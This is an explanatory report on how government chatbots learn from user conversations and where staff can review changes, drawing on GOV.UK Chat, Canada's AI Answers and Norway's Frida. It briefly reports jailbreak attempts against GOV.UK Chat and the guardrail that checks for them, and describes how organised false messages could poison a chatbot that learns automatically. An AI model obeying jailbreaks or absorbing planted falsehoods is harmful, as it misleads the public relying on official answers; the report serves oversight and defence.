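# Human review in government chatbots that learn from user conversations

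## How a government chatbot learns from conversations and where staff can review it

A government chatbot is a program on a public website or in an app that answers people's questions about taxes, benefits, permits and local services. Older chatbots pick from answers that staff prepared in advance. Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, works this way, although CFJC Today reports that the agency has also piloted a version that composes its own answers. Newer chatbots use a language model, which is software that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. One example is America.gov, which the US government opened on 29 September 2026. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the service draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility. At launch it only gave information,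 with applications and renewals planned from 2027.

Agencies that run chatbots usually keep a conversation log, a record of what users asked, what the chatbot answered and how users reacted. Staff can use the log to find answers that fail and improve them. An adaptation is any change in later answers that results from earlier conversations, whether a civil servant or a program makes it. Such a change can correct or spread a mistake across the whole country overnight, so it matters whether staff review happens before the agency uses a conversation, before a change is released, before a user reads an answer, when a problem arises during a conversation, or some time afterwards. Few governments have documented a chatbot that changes itself, and most of what researchers know about automatic learning comes from laboratory systems and company chatbots.

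### One question, from message to log

A hypothetical benefits agency uses the newer kind of chatbot. The chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day, with three answers in each, and 200 of those conversations are about one earnings rule. These figures are also invented, and are round to keep the arithmetic easy. The rule requires claimants to report what they earn, except that full-time students may leave out summer wages below a set limit. A student who worked in a café in July and August asks the chatbot whether she has to report her pay.

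Her message takes much the same path as one sent to the British chatbot described in *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Staff there study the chatbot's logs but do not train the model on them. Software first scans her message for anything shaped like a phone number, email address or payment card number. If it finds one, it rejects the message and tells her so. Otherwise it saves the question in a database, and a language model sorts the question into one of several categories, which determines how the system responds.

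The software then searches the agency's knowledge base, the set of approved texts from which the chatbot draws its answers. This has already been split into short passages and indexed. A separate model has computed a list of numbers that represents each passage's meaning, and passages about similar things have similar lists. The software computes a list for the student's question too, and fetches the passages whose lists are closest to it. It can therefore match a question about a café to a page headed "Income from employment" even if the two share no words. The language model receives the question and the passages, with an instruction to use nothing else, and drafts a reply. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Another automatic check examines the draft for tone, quality and improper advice before the student sees it with links to the source pages.

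Finally, the software stores the question, the answer and details of the model's intermediate output. DSIT keeps these records for 12 months and gives access only to authorised members of its AI team. At the invented agency, a 12-month log would hold about 3.65 million conversations. That is too many to read in full, so anyone using the log must first choose which conversations to look at.

The answer may be wrong even though the chatbot has learned nothing from anyone. The page may be out of date, or the search may fetch the rule for the self-employed. The model may also omit "full-time" and wrongly tell a part-time student that she has nothing to report, and she may well thank the chatbot for that answer.

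### Five kinds of adaptation

In the simplest arrangement, people make the changes. Staff read part of the log, notice that answers about summer wages omit the limit, and rewrite the page or the chatbot's instructions. For example, Canada's federal government began testing a chatbot called AI Answers on its main website in summer 2025. Hundreds of users in the second trial asked about the tool itself, so the team wrote a page about it and let the chatbot read that page (Canada.ca Experience Office, 2025). When the government announced its budget on 4 November 2025, the team added instructions about it within the hour, then tested questions against the new pages.

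Scripted chatbots change in much the same way. *High-quality Conversational Systems* (Ackerman, Anaby-Tavor and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which designers use logs to add topics, retire old ones and correct the example questions the software uses to recognise each topic. Norway's welfare agency has sometimes updated the answers of its chatbot, Frida, several times a day. A staff edit reaches every user who asks about the subject, and staff can undo it by restoring the old text if someone saved it.

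America.gov shows how quickly a central change might reach all of a chatbot's users. On its first day, the chatbot answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election by citing federal assessments. A day later, it answered the same question by saying that it did not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings, and the White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated". Nothing connects the change to what users had typed, so this is poor evidence about learning from conversations. But if officials changed the settings, one decision changed the answer for the whole public in a day, and outsiders could not tell who had made it.

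In a second kind of adaptation, software updates stored answers or search rankings. If users who ask about summer wages keep opening the third page on the list, a program can move that page to the top. It can also save an answer that users rated well and give it to the model when a similar question arrives. AI Answers does something close to this, with people in the loop. In *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a presentation for the Canada School of Public Service, the project's technical adviser lists previous questions and answers among the material that the model receives, together with "golden answers" that subject experts have validated. Without the experts, a stored answer could start to influence the replies to everyone with a similar question within minutes of the conversation that produced it. Staff can delete a bad answer quickly once they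 know which entry caused the problem, so the log has to record which stored answers the model received each time.

A chatbot may also remember an individual user. Often this memory lasts only for the conversation. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that earlier messages serve as context for new questions and that the user can clear them. Memory can also outlast the conversation. BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022, wrote short notes about each user. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who mentions a black cat, after which the software stores the sentence "I have a black cat" for use in later replies. A wrong note harms one person and is easy to erase, but it is hard for staff to notice. If the benefits chatbot has recorded that a part-time student studies full-time, only her answers will be wrong, and no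 set of test questions will show the fault.

The remaining two kinds change the language model itself. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning is further training, here on logged conversations or ratings, that changes those weights or adds a small set of new ones. With retrieval, staff edit a page that the model reads, and another person can read the same page and see what changed. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to whatever it reads, including pages on subjects that no logged conversation touched, and nobody can inspect the new weights for a mistake about students. If the agency has kept a copy of the previous version, it can return to it, which is called rollback, but it then loses everything else the model gained in the same round of training. To remove one bad conversation and keep the rest, the agency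 would have to train again without it.

The idea of a chatbot that learns from its users developed through work on the fourth kind of learning, fine-tuning in batches. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot" that made small talk with paid crowdworkers. After each message, the chatbot estimated how satisfied its partner was. If the estimate was above a threshold, the partner's next message became an example for the chatbot to imitate. If it was below, the chatbot apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?", and the reply became a different kind of training example. The researchers periodically retrained the model on all the data it had gathered. They left the data unfiltered because they wanted a process that would run without developers.

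Learning from conversations with users improved the chatbot, but it helped much less when the chatbot had started with more examples of human conversation. A model that started from 20,000 such examples picked the right reply from 20 candidates 30.3% of the time, and 39.7% after it had also learned from 60,000 user replies and 60,000 user corrections. A model that started from 131,000 examples rose only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Training the chatbot on its own replies made it worse, even when the researchers used only replies that users had seemed to like. The results may also not apply to public services, because the chatbot was learning small talk, in which two strangers can each imitate the other. A claimant does not talk like a benefits officer, and Hancock and colleagues thought it unclear whether imitation would work in conversations where the two sides have different roles. They expected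 the corrections to remain usable, but even that is doubtful for a benefits agency, since a person who asks what the rule is can seldom say what the answer should have been.

BlenderBot 3 applied the idea on the open internet, where users could click a thumb up or a thumb down beside each message. After a thumb down, they could give a reason, such as that the reply was off topic, nonsensical or rude. Shuster and colleagues called this continual learning, but noted that they would train the model in successive large batches and that it would not change while people were using it. A year later, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reported the results. The team had collected more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. About 30% of participants had sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot, so the team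 paid people to label a sample of the messages. They used these labels and the users' feedback to build a scoring model that determined which replies the training should encourage. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the retrained model's replies as good, against 85.3% for the original. They were judging general conversation, in which a bad reply rarely causes anyone a serious financial loss.

Researchers have since found ways for models to learn more from each exchange. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares a model's reply with the one it would have written if it had seen the user's next message, and trains the model on the difference. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses people's corrections to a model's drafts, and allows for the possibility that later users want different things from the users whose edits were logged. *Different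 Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses the problem that one user's reply may call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or may justify no lasting change. If the student writes back, "That's wrong, I'm part-time," her correction applies to part-time students. A model that learns it too broadly will now give full-time students the wrong answer.

Under the fifth kind, continuous updating, the model changes without pause while it serves the public. This is still mostly a proposal. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on a fixed set of real conversations and proposed a constantly updating public model as a future step. The closest experiment is probably Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026), in which small models did 30 tasks a day for simulated users and were fine-tuned each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Some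 of the 127 runs lasted a simulated year. Each morning's model started from the previous night's training, so a bad lesson could affect the behaviour that the model learned from next. When the model judged its own work, it improved for a while and then got worse.

Strictly speaking, these were very small batches, but they show why continuous updating is awkward to reverse. An agency can go back to any nightly version it has saved, but it first has to work out which night's update caused the damage, and by then many more updates may have followed. Neither AI Answers nor the British chatbot updates its model this way.

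### Where a person can stand

A checkpoint is a point in the chatbot's operation where a person must or may review something, before or after it takes effect. There are six to choose from.

| Checkpoint | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The details the agency plans to keep, the reasons, and the rules of the privacy filter | Storage of particular details, or any use of conversations for learning |
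| Selection for learning | Individual conversations, ratings and corrections that might become lessons | A false, malicious or private example, before it shapes later answers |
| Release | The new text, ranking or model version, with test results | A change, before it reaches any user |
| Live answer | The user's question, the draft answer and the passages behind it | One wrong answer, before the user reads it |
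| Handoff | The conversation so far and the reason for the transfer | Further answers from the chatbot in that conversation |
| Later audit | A sample of past conversations, with their sources | Repetition of a fault, but not the answers already given |

At collection, reviewers mostly judge the rules for what the agency keeps, because the aim is to decide this before anybody reads the conversations. A narrow rule, such as a filter that looks for the format of a card number, will let a name through. The AI Answers presentation showed a wider one. When the product manager typed in a name and a phone number, the software blanked out both and did not send the question to the model.

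The two chatbots from the history above differed most at selection. Hancock and colleagues had no people involved at that stage, while Xu and colleagues paid people to label a sample and used software to extend their judgement to the rest. An agency that followed Xu and colleagues would still have to decide who does the labelling, because crowdworkers can recognise an insult but are unlikely to know the earnings rule.

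At release, the reviewer has a specific update to approve or refuse. Staff usually run a regression test before each change, using a fixed set of questions with known good answers to see whether anything has got worse. Ackerman and colleagues recommend continually updating the set from the log because people's questions change. During the pandemic, for example, questions about quarantine gave way to questions about vaccines. The test can only find faults in what it asks about, so if every student in the set studies full-time, it will miss the part-time error.

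Review of live answers is the only checkpoint that can catch a particular mistake, whatever its cause, before it reaches the user. Staff at the invented agency would have to review 30,000 drafts a day. Handoff, the transfer of a live conversation from the chatbot to a member of staff, needs far fewer people, but something has to trigger it, and the user may already have read a wrong answer by then. Staff must also be available to take over. The consultancy Capgemini surveyed European government services, gave their chatbots an average maturity score of 39.5 out of 100, and found that few could connect users to human support.

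Auditors review conversations last and see the most, because they have the whole conversation and time to look up the rule. Experts from 15 departments evaluated at least 30% of the answers in the public trials of AI Answers, according to FWD50's *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026), the programme note for a talk at a Canadian conference on digital government. The departments also found faults in their own websites, including outdated instructions for submitting forms. No check on learning would have caught those, because the chatbot was repeating an official page. The trials were modest in scale, though, with 7,851 questions across the first three, about a quarter of what the invented agency answers in a day.

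The available checkpoints depend on the kind of adaptation. A staff edit or a new batch-trained model can wait for release approval, a decision by named staff that the change may reach the public. A note about one user takes effect mid-conversation, so in practice only live review, handoff or audit will find it. With continuous updating, staff have no fixed version to approve, because the model they tested in the morning has changed by the afternoon. An agency that wants release approval has to hold updates back until someone has tested them, which means returning to fine-tuning in batches.

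The kind of adaptation also affects exposure, the number of people who receive a faulty answer before staff find and fix it. Suppose that each conversation at the invented agency comes from a different person. A wrong note in one student's stored memory exposes only that student, however long it lasts. A wrong stored answer about the earnings rule exposes 200 people a day, or 1,400 a week, if the chatbot uses it every time. A round of fine-tuning that makes the model more likely to get conditions and exceptions wrong could affect any of the chatbot's 10,000 daily conversations, including those on subjects that nobody thought to test.

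## The case for keeping user conversations out of the model

The most restrictive view is that a chatbot should learn nothing from its users. Staff may read the conversation log and act on it, but the software never turns what users type into training data, stored answers or search rankings. The knowledge base holds only text that officials have written and can justify from the rules. An agency that takes this view has no case-by-case decisions to make at the selection checkpoint, because it has already decided to select nothing.

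One argument for keeping conversations out is that users are an unreliable source on the rules. If a thousand people tell the benefits chatbot that part-time students may leave out their summer wages, that is good evidence that the agency has explained the rule badly, but not that they are right. It also seems safer to keep facts in official pages than in a model's weights. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 general-purpose models on 22,066 questions and answers generated from British government web pages. Performance varied widely, and the models seldom declined to answer. These results don't show whether training on conversations makes a model worse, but they are a reason to distrust facts recalled from a model's training, whatever the training data.

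Keeping conversations out of the model also lets staff trace a wrong answer to its cause. They can open the record of the conversation and see what the search fetched and what the model wrote. If the page is wrong, they correct it, and if the search fetched the wrong page, they adjust the search. Training on conversations would add a cause that nobody can look up. A model that never trains on user conversations is still not transparent, since its maker trained it on text the agency has not seen. Its answers may also shift when the agency moves to a newer version, but the agency knows the date of that change, and staff can run the same questions before and after it.

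Privacy is another reason to keep conversations out of the model. Majithia and colleagues warn that what people disclose to chatbots can turn up later in unexpected contexts. It is also far easier to delete a conversation from a database than from a model, because no single command removes it from the model's weights. The Government Digital Service, part of DSIT, runs the British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, and lets users opt out of having their data analysed. According to its *Deleting opted-out end user data in BigQuery*, a developer then types one command with the user's ID, and the software deletes that person's data from the analysis database.

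Finally, if a chatbot doesn't learn from its users, outsiders cannot use false ratings or typed messages to change how it answers other people. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 attempts during two public pilots to "jailbreak" the chatbot (trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply). The safeguards stopped all of them. If one had succeeded, that user would have seen a bad answer, but the next user's answer would not have changed.

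### How GOV.UK Chat finds and checks an answer

GOV.UK Chat comes close to this arrangement. The British government's website has more than 700,000 pages. Software removes the types of document that are likely to contain personal data or that don't suit a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000 pages by DSIT's estimate, split into roughly 700,000 passages. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the search index, so corrections to official guidance reach the chatbot without anyone retraining the model.

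To keep passages in context, the software described in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) splits pages along their headings and gives the model each passage with its headings and a description of the page. If the invented benefits agency did the same, a sentence about summer wages would arrive with "Full-time students" written above it, and the model would be less likely to leave out the condition. After the search has matched passages to the question by meaning, a second step moves current and authoritative types of document up the list. Content designers helped to set the weights for this step, whereas a system that learned from its users might have set them from clicks.

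The model that sorts incoming messages can return a greeting, explain that the chatbot does not give advice, or pass the question to the search. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it. If the website covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and directs the user to the nearest guidance.

Two further checks use a language model, which makes them somewhat slower. The first examines the user's question for a jailbreak attempt and returns a pass or a fail. The second compares the draft answer with a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any it breaks. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* gives personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal as examples of what the rules exclude.

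The team added the check on answers in 2024, after colleagues trying to break the system exposed problems that better instructions to the model seemed unlikely to fix. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) records that the team considered fine-tuning a model on artificial examples to do the checking. It decided against this because a pilot deadline was approaching and fine-tuning would need a large training set and repeated retraining. These reasons are practical and concern one component, so they don't suggest that the team objects to training in principle.

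### What the accuracy figures measure

The team has relied on human judgement from the start. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes how experts assessed the chatbot's answers and the pages they were based on through three internal phases. A dozen members of the public then tried the chatbot, and after that the team invited 1,000 people to a pilot.

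Evaluation now takes three forms. In automated tests, software sends prepared questions to the chatbot or one of its components and compares the results with the expected ones. Some of these tests use an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In manual evaluation, content designers and subject experts from several departments read and score conversations. While the public uses the service, live monitoring flags possible faults for a person to check.

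The team judges each new version by six criteria and aims to improve at least one without making the others worse. The failures in the right-hand column are invented.

| Criterion | What it requires | How an answer about summer wages could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer keeps strictly to the guidance that the search fetched | It mentions a deadline that none of the pages contains |
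| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot deals correctly with questions outside its scope | It explains student loans |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | It gives the wrong limit |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | It leaves out "full-time" |
| Reliability | The chatbot performs and answers consistently | It tells one student to report her wages and another in the same position not to |
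| Reputational safety | The answer avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | It makes a joke about benefit fraud |

None of the six covers whether the official page is right. If the agency forgot to update the limit on its website, an answer that repeated the old limit could get full marks. Making official text the only authority creates this risk, and Canadian departments did find outdated instructions on their own sites during the AI Answers trials.

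The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics by March 2026. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and many of the answers that failed were partly correct. The Government Digital Service credits the improvement to both its data scientists and better underlying models. A chatbot can therefore get much better without training on its users' conversations, though nobody tested whether such training would have helped more.

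The chatbot also answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers it gives, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. The inaccurate answers matter most for a benefits claimant, because a person who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

The service opened quietly to users of the government's smartphone app on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users, who must opt in before they can use the chatbot (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). Between the two dates, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), which also reports that the chatbot performed as well as in the latest pilot. At that level, about 1,300 of the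 questions received an inaccurate answer if all of them were within scope. The team's August 2026 post on the app's design gives no newer figure.

The chatbot did less well in an outside test in May, when the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the public, asked it a range of common tax questions. LITRG praised some of the replies in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), but the chatbot wrongly said that a person who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a lot of tax. The chatbot also told someone with a pension of £33,000 that they need not pay back their winter fuel payment, though they would have to if other income took their total taxable income above £35,000. It did go on to suggest checking the threshold. LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below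 90% on tax, though from a much smaller sample.

### What happens to the conversations

British officials have not quite promised never to train a model on what people tell GOV.UK Chat. In its public record of October 2025, DSIT states that it does not train the model and that it uses its sets of example questions only for evaluation. But it also says the chatbot generates its output from official content and "previous question and answer examples". DSIT does not explain what these examples are. They may be earlier messages in the same conversation, which the chatbot does use as context, or samples that staff have written. If they came from other users' conversations, those users would be shaping the answers without any training.

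The privacy notice does not rule out training on conversations either. In it, DSIT promises not to sell people's data or share it for marketing, but it makes no such promise about training, and one of its stated purposes, to "improve GOV.UK Chat", is broad enough to include it. DSIT does say that Anthropic, which makes the model, has no access to the conversations, because the model runs in accounts that the government controls. Other agencies may have to rely on a contract to stop a supplier from training on their logs. The record and this version of the notice both date from a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, and the service has since opened to everyone with the app. Both documents describe a practice that a later team could change.

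Even if the practice never changes, the log remains, and a benefits chatbot's log may be very sensitive. Majithia and colleagues cite research from 2000 on 27 British advice agencies, whose clients asked about debt, unemployment and HIV. People will disclose a lot to get help. One reader asked for help with a visa in a public comment on the post announcing GOV.UK Chat's launch, and the published version has gaps where the passport and application numbers should be. Moderators removed personal information from another reader's comment on the pilots. People are likely to be less careful in what looks like a private chat.

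Users receive sensible but conflicting advice. DSIT's terms of use have them agree not to enter personal data, while LITRG tells them to give as much information as possible because the quality of the answer is likely to depend on it. The student with the café job cannot get a correct answer without revealing that she studies full-time and how much she earned, but each of these details also makes her easier to identify.

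Redaction, the removal of personal details from text, is the usual remedy. GOV.UK Chat's filter rejects a message instead of editing it, and uses regular expressions to search for patterns of characters, such as 16 digits in a row. Regular expressions miss a sentence such as "my husband moved out in June and I've stopped work because of my epilepsy", which has no name or number in it but might let a neighbour recognise the writer. A language model could find and remove some of these details, but the person's entitlement often depends on them.

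When the filter misses personal data, the model processes it with the rest of the question. A later check is supposed to withhold any draft answer that contains personal data. By then the software has already saved the question, and the check does not remove the data from the log.

Services differ a good deal in how long they keep this detail. The government keeps its copy of a GOV.UK Chat conversation for 12 months, even if the user clears the conversation from their phone. A trial assistant for businesses keeps transcripts for 90 days, according to its *Privacy policy AI assistant trial*. Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy for our AI Virtual Assistant and live chat* says the council would normally keep a summary of what a person told the assistant but may keep the full conversation. For live chats, the council also stores a label, chosen by software, that marks the conversation as positive,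 neutral or negative.

DSIT says it needs the longer period to find faults that its own tests have missed. This has some merit, because many questions about tax and benefits come up once a year. With a 90-day log, the benefits agency could not compare this September's questions about summer wages with last September's. But it could keep a count of topics and a few hundred redacted examples for that comparison, and delete the rest.

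Few people are meant to read the log. At GOV.UK Chat, the system records each time one of the authorised staff opens it. Suppliers may also have access. The DVLA's *Contact Centre Chatbot service* describes a scripted chatbot at Britain's driver licensing agency, whose supplier may see data, with permission, when it investigates an incident. DSIT will share data if the law requires it, for example under a court order or to prevent fraud. A claimant who asks the benefits chatbot what happens to people who forgot to report some wages may not realise that she is making a record of having forgotten. Keeping conversations out of training does not protect her from this, so the agency also needs rules about what it stores and who may open it.

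### Repeated mistakes and influence through staff

The obvious objection is that a chatbot that cannot learn will repeat a mistake until staff notice it. If the invented agency's chatbot gets the earnings rule wrong every time and staff take two weeks to find out, 2,800 people will have read the wrong answer. Even after staff find the fault, they may not be able to fix it quickly. The Government Digital Service does not make special fixes for particular questions, on the grounds that every improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. If the cause is a badly written page, the department can rewrite it and the chatbot will soon use the new text. If the model gives wrong answers from a well-written page, users may have to wait for the next general improvement.

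Learning from user conversations would often not reveal a mistake any sooner. Someone who gives their sister a house and is told by the chatbot that no tax is due has no reason to complain. They may learn the truth from the tax office many months later, and they are unlikely to go back and tell the chatbot. The log then shows a wrong answer that seemed to satisfy the user, and a system that learned from it would become more likely to repeat the error. I would not apply this argument to every mistake.

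The case for keeping user conversations out of the model is weak for faults that users can see at once, such as an irrelevant page or a misunderstood question. In the website pilot, some people phrased questions in ways the chatbot could not confidently answer, and in some cases they got no answer. Staff noticed this and enabled the chatbot to ask for clarification. Software that learned from rephrased questions might have detected the problem earlier.

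A deeper objection is that the position contradicts itself. Users still influence the chatbot through the staff who read the logs, only more slowly. When Canadians kept asking AI Answers about itself, its team wrote a new page, so users' questions changed its sources. Users can also influence the chatbot through test questions. If staff take these from the logs and release the version that scores best, the people who use the chatbot most will have helped choose that version.

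Taken literally, the rule that nothing should change because of what users type would forbid staff to learn anything from the log. A workable version lets users influence which subjects staff look at, while the official rules determine what staff write. If 500 people organised to tell the benefits chatbot that the earnings limit no longer exists, an automatic system could learn the false claim from all 500 messages. A member of staff who saw the same messages would look up the limit, find it unchanged and perhaps make the page clearer. The agency can enforce this version of the rule by requiring every edit to cite the law or guidance that supports it.

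Users still have influence when their conversations only guide what the team pays attention to, but some have more than others. At its launch, GOV.UK Chat was available only in a smartphone app, to people who had signed in and opted to use it. People who had no smartphone, or who rang the helpline instead, left nothing in the log, so a team that sets its priorities from the log will be slow to find out which pages confuse them.

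## The case for staff approval of every change before release

A less restrictive position is that the chatbot may learn from conversations, but named staff must approve anything it has learned before it reaches the public. Software may search the conversation log for answers that fail, draft better ones or train a new version of the model.

The best argument for approving every change before release is that one decision covers every later answer on the subject. At the invented benefits agency, 200 conversations a day concern the earnings rule, with three answers in each. If staff took one minute to check each answer before the user saw it, that rule alone would require ten hours of checking a day. An expert who spends two hours getting a stored answer right provides most of what is needed for about 73,000 conversations a year. Few people know benefit law well, and reviewing stored answers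 is the most effective use of their time. However, a mistake that the expert approves could affect just as many conversations.

### From forty complaints to one answer

Suppose the agency's stored answer on earnings reads, "You must report everything you earn." In September, 40 users object to it, and most say students may leave out their summer wages.

Staff first have to choose which conversations to study. For *AI as an organizational agent to nurture*, Maragno, Tangi and colleagues (2022) interviewed people who run chatbots at six European public bodies. One project manager described collecting the questions that the chatbot could not answer, counting the topics and starting with the most frequent. This is a sensible use of time, but a rare mistake that costs someone a month's benefit will stay near the bottom of the list. Complaints are a biased sample too, since people only complain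 if they suspect that an answer is wrong. The benefits agency therefore adds 60 conversations, chosen at random from the month's 6,000 about the rule. Of the 60, 48 come from people who are not students, so an answer written only for the complainants would have opened with an exception that most readers cannot use.

Next, staff remove personal data. The expert needs to know whether each student studies full-time and earned less than the limit, but not where she worked or her exact earnings. Staff can write "full-time, under the limit, August" in the record and leave out the café. This avoids much of the conflict between privacy and accuracy.

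A language model then drafts a replacement from the complaints: "Students do not have to report wages from summer jobs." The evidence that comes with the draft shows that 22 of the 40 complaints come from full-time students under the limit, who are right. Another 11 come from part-time students, who are wrong, and the other seven do not give enough detail to tell. The draft would correct the answer for the 22 but wrongly tell the 11 that they do not have to report their wages.

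The subject expert checks the draft against the rule in force, not against the old answer or the number of people who complained. She also notices that the official page does not explain what happens if a student goes over the limit. The policy team tells her that such a student must report all her summer wages, not just the part above the limit. Her version reads: "You must normally report everything you earn. If you study full-time, you can leave out your wages from July and August, provided that they total less than the limit. If they total more, report all of them." She has the web page corrected to match, and gives the answer an expiry date because the limit changes in April. A manager whom Maragno and colleagues interviewed likewise said that new information in the chatbot has to agree with what staff say at the counter.

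An accurate answer can still deserve a complaint. Rognsvåg (2026), in *Nordmenn har brukt 8,8 milliarder tokens på Skatteetatens KI-chat*, recalls a woman who asked the Norwegian tax agency's chatbot about a passport problem and then spent eight hours on a bus to Tromsø. The agency denied that the chatbot had made a mistake, but the chatbot had not answered exactly what she wanted to know. An approver who only checks whether each sentence is true would find nothing to fix. This is one reason to choose approvers who know the service and its users. Maragno and colleagues' interviewees thought this knowledge mattered more than technical skill.

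### Tests, gradual release and rollback

The new answer then goes through regression tests. The earnings rule depends on the person's study status (full-time, part-time or none), whether the wages are below the limit, and whether the person earned them in summer. That makes 12 combinations, and the person can leave out the wages in only one of them.

A rule with ten yes-or-no conditions would have 1,024 combinations, too many to test by hand. For chatbots, Ackerman and colleagues recommend combinatorial testing, mainly to cover the different ways people write. The tester chooses a small set of questions in which every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Research they cite suggests that testing all pairs typically finds 47% to 97% of the faults in software. But six questions can cover every pair in the earnings rule and still miss the full-time student with low summer wages.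 The correct answer to all six would be to report the wages, so the faulty old answer would pass, and the agency should therefore test all 12 combinations.

Staff also need to rerun questions on other subjects. If the old version got 380 of 400 questions right and the new one gets 385, the change may have corrected 12 answers and spoiled seven, one of which could be about the deadline for an appeal. The approver therefore has to see which answers got worse as well as the total. Ackerman and colleagues give the testing to someone other than the person who trains the chatbot, which helps because people tend to test for the mistakes they have already thought of.

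| What the approver must see | What must block release |
|---|---|
| The complaints and the random sample, without personal details | Nobody can show which conversations led to the change |
| The old and new answers side by side | The new answer drops a condition or an exception without a reason |
| The rule in force and the date it took effect | The answer conflicts with the rule, or will soon be out of date and has no expiry date |
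| Every test question that got worse | There is a new mistake about money, deadlines or a duty to report |
| The plan for release and rollback | Nobody on duty can withdraw the answer |

After approval, the agency can release the change to a small share of users. At 5%, a mistake in the earnings answer would reach about 10 people a day instead of 200. But a small trial makes mistakes harder to notice. The old answer drew one complaint per 150 conversations (40 in 6,000). A week's trial would cover 70 conversations, so even if the new answer were just as bad, the agency could expect only one complaint every two weeks. Staff would therefore have to read the 70 conversations themselves. Only about 14 would come from students, which is a reason to run the trial for longer or with more users.

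A gradual release can also be unfair. If staff test a correction on 5% of users after the expert has confirmed that the old answer is wrong, they knowingly leave the other 95% with the wrong answer. When the correction is a short text that an expert has checked, it is better to withdraw the old answer at once, send people to the corrected web page, and give everyone the new text when it has passed its tests. A gradual release is more useful when staff cannot predict the side effects of a change, as with a new model.

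Agencies can also stage a release by audience or subject. According to Biometric Update's *chatbots to assume active role in government operations*, the British government planned to extend GOV.UK Chat from its app to the wider website. Rognsvåg reports that the Norwegian tax agency, whose chatbot held about 517,000 conversations in the first nine months of 2026, advises others to start with a limited area, learn from practice and expand gradually. Its users' questions follow the tax year, with many about tax cards in December and tax returns in spring, so the timing of a trial matters. If the benefits agency tested its answer about summer wages in March, the trial would probably reveal few problems because hardly anyone would ask about summer wages then.

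An agency whose advisers use an internal AI service could also try changes on them first, since they are more likely than claimants to recognise a wrong rule. Advisers at Norway's welfare agency, Nav, for example, put 4,000 queries a day to an internal service called Bob, according to *Ingen vedtak i Nav fattes av KI* (Skårderud, 2026).

Before release, staff should write down what would make them withdraw the change, because people who have worked on something for weeks will find reasons to give it more time. For the earnings answer, one confirmed case of the chatbot telling a part-time student to leave out her wages would be enough. The person on duty could then roll back the change without calling a meeting. Rolling back only works if the agency has kept the old stored answers and the instructions, search settings and model used with them, since the fault may lie in how they interact.

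Rollback cannot help people who have already read the wrong answer, and an agency can seldom contact them if they used the chatbot anonymously. In this example, it would also restore an answer that staff know is wrong for full-time students. The agency therefore needs another fallback, such as a link to the official page or the helpline number. If the trial goes well, staff release the new answer to everyone and add the 12 questions to the permanent test set.

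### How Nav's staff maintained Frida

Nav launched its chatbot, Frida, in 2018, and staff at its contact centre wrote the answers in advance. Frida got better at answering only when staff changed those answers or the example questions that the software used to recognise a topic.

Steinstø (2020), in *Bruk av chatbot i praksis*, studied Frida through interviews, observation and chat logs. The staff who did this work, whom Nav calls trainers, received reports of questions that Frida could not answer and of conversations in which users expressed satisfaction or annoyance. They paid most attention to the annoyed users. They also took suggestions from advisers and usually read about 2% of all conversations, because nobody could tell whether an answer was right without reading it. At the invented agency, 2% would be 200 conversations a day.

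To add a topic, a trainer wrote examples of how people might ask about it, then tested whether Frida recognised it in other questions. The software supplier's manual suggested at least 20 examples and 10 to 15 test questions per topic. Ideally, different people wrote the two sets, and the Bergen office had two trainers who could divide the work this way.

The tests also revealed conflicts between topics. Frida normally accepted a topic only if the software gave it a probability of at least 45% and at least 15 percentage points more than the next one. Suppose a question about café wages scored 70% for "employment income". After a trainer adds a topic called "student wages", the scores might be 48% for the old topic and 40% for the new one. The old topic now leads by only 8 points, so Frida can no longer give the specific answer it gave before, although nobody has edited it. A reviewer who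 read only the new text would miss this problem.

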